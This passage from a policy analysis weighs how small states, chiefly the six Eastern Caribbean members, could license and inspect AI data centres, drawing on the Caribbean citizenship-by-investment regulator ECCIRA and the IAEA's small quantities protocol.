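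A regulator funded by fees also needs its members to keep running the programmes it regulates. Saint Kitts and Nevis announced on 13 November 2026 that it would wind down its citizenship programme, according to The Rio Times' *St Kitts to Wind Down Citizenship Sales* (2026). Under Grenada's bill, the act expires only when all participating states have ended their programmes, so the remaining states may have to support ECCIRA with fees from fewer applicants. The AI regulator would have a similar problem if a large member left. If the state with 180,000 people withdrew and the budget stayed the same, the smallest member's contribution would rise from US$200,000 to about US$255,000.

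The agency might also suspend all six states for one member's breach, as the United States did with their aviation rating. With separate assessments of the regulator and each state, only Dominica would lose its certificate if smuggling occurred there.

The regulator could also act against a member before the agency did. Under ECCIRA's draft, a national office that breaks the rules gets a notice and has 30 days to reply. If it does nothing, the authority makes the failure public and can impose an action plan. As a last step, it can charge a levy or cut the number of citizenship applicants the state may approve. An AI regulator could instead freeze new licences in the state. It would have to act much faster, because Scher and colleagues' draft gives a government only five days to explain a suspected violation.

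The six states cannot bind the agency through their own treaty, so separate treatment would have to be part of the agency's rules. ECCIRA's members have already found that a shared regulator may not satisfy an outside authority. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission asked all five to end their citizenship-by-investment programmes by June 2028, according to IMI Daily's *ECCIRA and the future of Caribbean Citizenship by Investment programmes*. Under new EU rules, running such a programme is a ground for suspending visa-free travel, however well a state regulates it. The Jamaica Gleaner's *OECS leaders seek high-level EU meeting to discuss CBI* (2026) reported that the governments hoped to send a joint mission to Brussels. An AI agency could similarly decide that it wanted no large clusters in small states.

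Separate assessment also fails if the shared regulator is at fault, because all six states depend on it. The agency's inspectors could supervise the licensed sites until the regulator recovered, but the agency would have to agree to that in advance.

### Lighter duties for states with little to regulate

A shared regulator is an elaborate institution for countries that may never host a large data centre. The costs in the table are based on the invented budget above.

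| Arrangement | Yearly cost to a small state | Main security weakness | What the government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared regulator | US$200,000 to US$373,000, plus an official on call | A breach at one office exposes six countries | The final say on safety licences |
| Lighter duties | Part of one official's time | Clusters that nobody declares | Very little until a large site arrives |
| A larger state's decisions | Part of one official's time | Nobody inspects local sites | Control over the safety standard |
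| The agency's own staff | An official on call, if the agency pays its inspectors | The agency judges its own work | Technical supervision of its sites |
| Provisional membership | The work of passing the act | Chips that arrive before the law does | Nothing permanent |

Since 1974, some states have been able to reduce their nuclear safeguards duties by signing a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed rules in their agreements with the IAEA. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024), a state qualifies if its nuclear material stays below fixed limits and none of it is in a nuclear facility.

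The original version of the small quantities protocol suspended too much, including IAEA inspections and the state's initial report on its nuclear material. *How States Benefit from Amending or Rescinding Small Quantities Protocols* (Mayhew and Pirnavskaia, 2022) explains that the IAEA therefore could not verify that a state qualified for the protocol. The agency granted the lighter duties as long as it had no information that cast doubt on the state's eligibility.

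In 2005 the IAEA's board approved a new version that suspends fewer rules and strengthens declarations and inspections, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. But states with the old text keep it until they agree to change or cancel it. Fifteen states still had the old text in 2024, and the IAEA could not draw a safeguards conclusion for any of them. According to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, this was the first annual statement in which the IAEA declined to draw a conclusion because of the old text.

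An AI agency could avoid this by never suspending the initial declaration or its own right to visit. A state with no large cluster would pass a short act that requires owners to declare their chips and punishes false declarations. The state would not need a licensing office or quarterly reports. Any later changes the agency made to the terms should apply to every state automatically.

The lighter duties would also have to end sooner than in the nuclear case. A reactor takes years to build, but a company can ship a few thousand chips in weeks. The full duties should therefore begin when a state approves a large shipment, before the data centre opens.

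This is the best choice for a remote country with no data centre, little transit trade and no business in registering foreign companies. A state with a busy port or a large company registry could become a haven, so it needs working controls even if it owns no chips.

### Borrowing a larger state's decisions or the agency's staff

Grenada could also pass a law that treats an AI model licensed in, say, Britain as licensed in Grenada. This makes sense for models, because the same model runs everywhere. Ratajczyk makes a similar argument for certifying types of aircraft. Relying on foreign licences does not work for data centres, because a British regulator would have no power to enter one in Grenada and little reason to want that power.

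The larger state would also set its standards for its own reasons, and might change them or refuse a licence in a trade dispute. It could repeal a law that the small state relies on. Niue's aviation law, for example, relied on a New Zealand act that no longer existed. A safer law would accept decisions from several named regulators and let the minister reject any decision. That would also spare a small government from choosing between American and Chinese approval.

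Adopting a larger country's licensing decisions suits a state that uses imported AI and hosts none, particularly one with close legal ties to the larger country, such as the Cook Islands or Niue. This works only if the larger country has a licensing system for AI, and few do yet.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the agency do the technical work for states that cannot do it themselves. Such a state would still need its own act, police and an official on call. But two visiting engineers would cost much less than a permanent office, and a prime minister would find it harder to put pressure on them. The agency could reduce the conflict of interest by having one team supervise sites and another decide on certificates.

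Relying on the agency would probably work best for an isolated country with one large data centre and no neighbours with similar laws. It is less attractive to a government that expects several sites or distrusts the large states behind the agency. The six Eastern Caribbean states could combine the two approaches, with their shared regulator issuing licences and the agency's engineers carrying out inspections. They could then manage with fewer than ten staff.

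### Membership while the laws are on their way

A state might also join provisionally and pass its laws later, but this needs a deadline with consequences. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives members 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but nothing happens automatically if they miss that deadline. More than 50 years after the treaty took effect, three members still had no such agreement in force, according to JAEA.

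Grenada's bill has a better model. It gives agents who already worked in the citizenship trade provisional approval for nine months, which lapses unless the authority confirms it by then. An AI agency could give a new member three years' provisional approval that lapses in the same way. During that time the state would have to declare its chips, name a contact and accept visits.

The agency would also have to limit the chips a provisional member could import, because they would still be in the country if the government missed the deadline and lost its status. It could, for example, limit provisional members to fewer chips than would require a data centre licence, unless the agency supervises the site itself.

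Provisional membership helps a government that wants to pass the law but lacks parliamentary time, like the one slow member of the six. It does little for a state whose draft bill has sat in a ministry for years, as many chemical weapons bills have.

The six could begin with lighter duties and a regional staff of two or three, and hire the rest when a company applied to build. But they could not wait until then to agree the treaty and pass the acts, because a company with ready money could deliver its servers long before a new regulator was able to start work. Governments agreed to create ECCIRA in a memorandum published in March 2024, according to the Eastern Caribbean Central Bank's *Caribbean Countries Establish Interim Regulatory Commission for Citizenship by Investment Programmes*, and did not expect it to start work until 2026.
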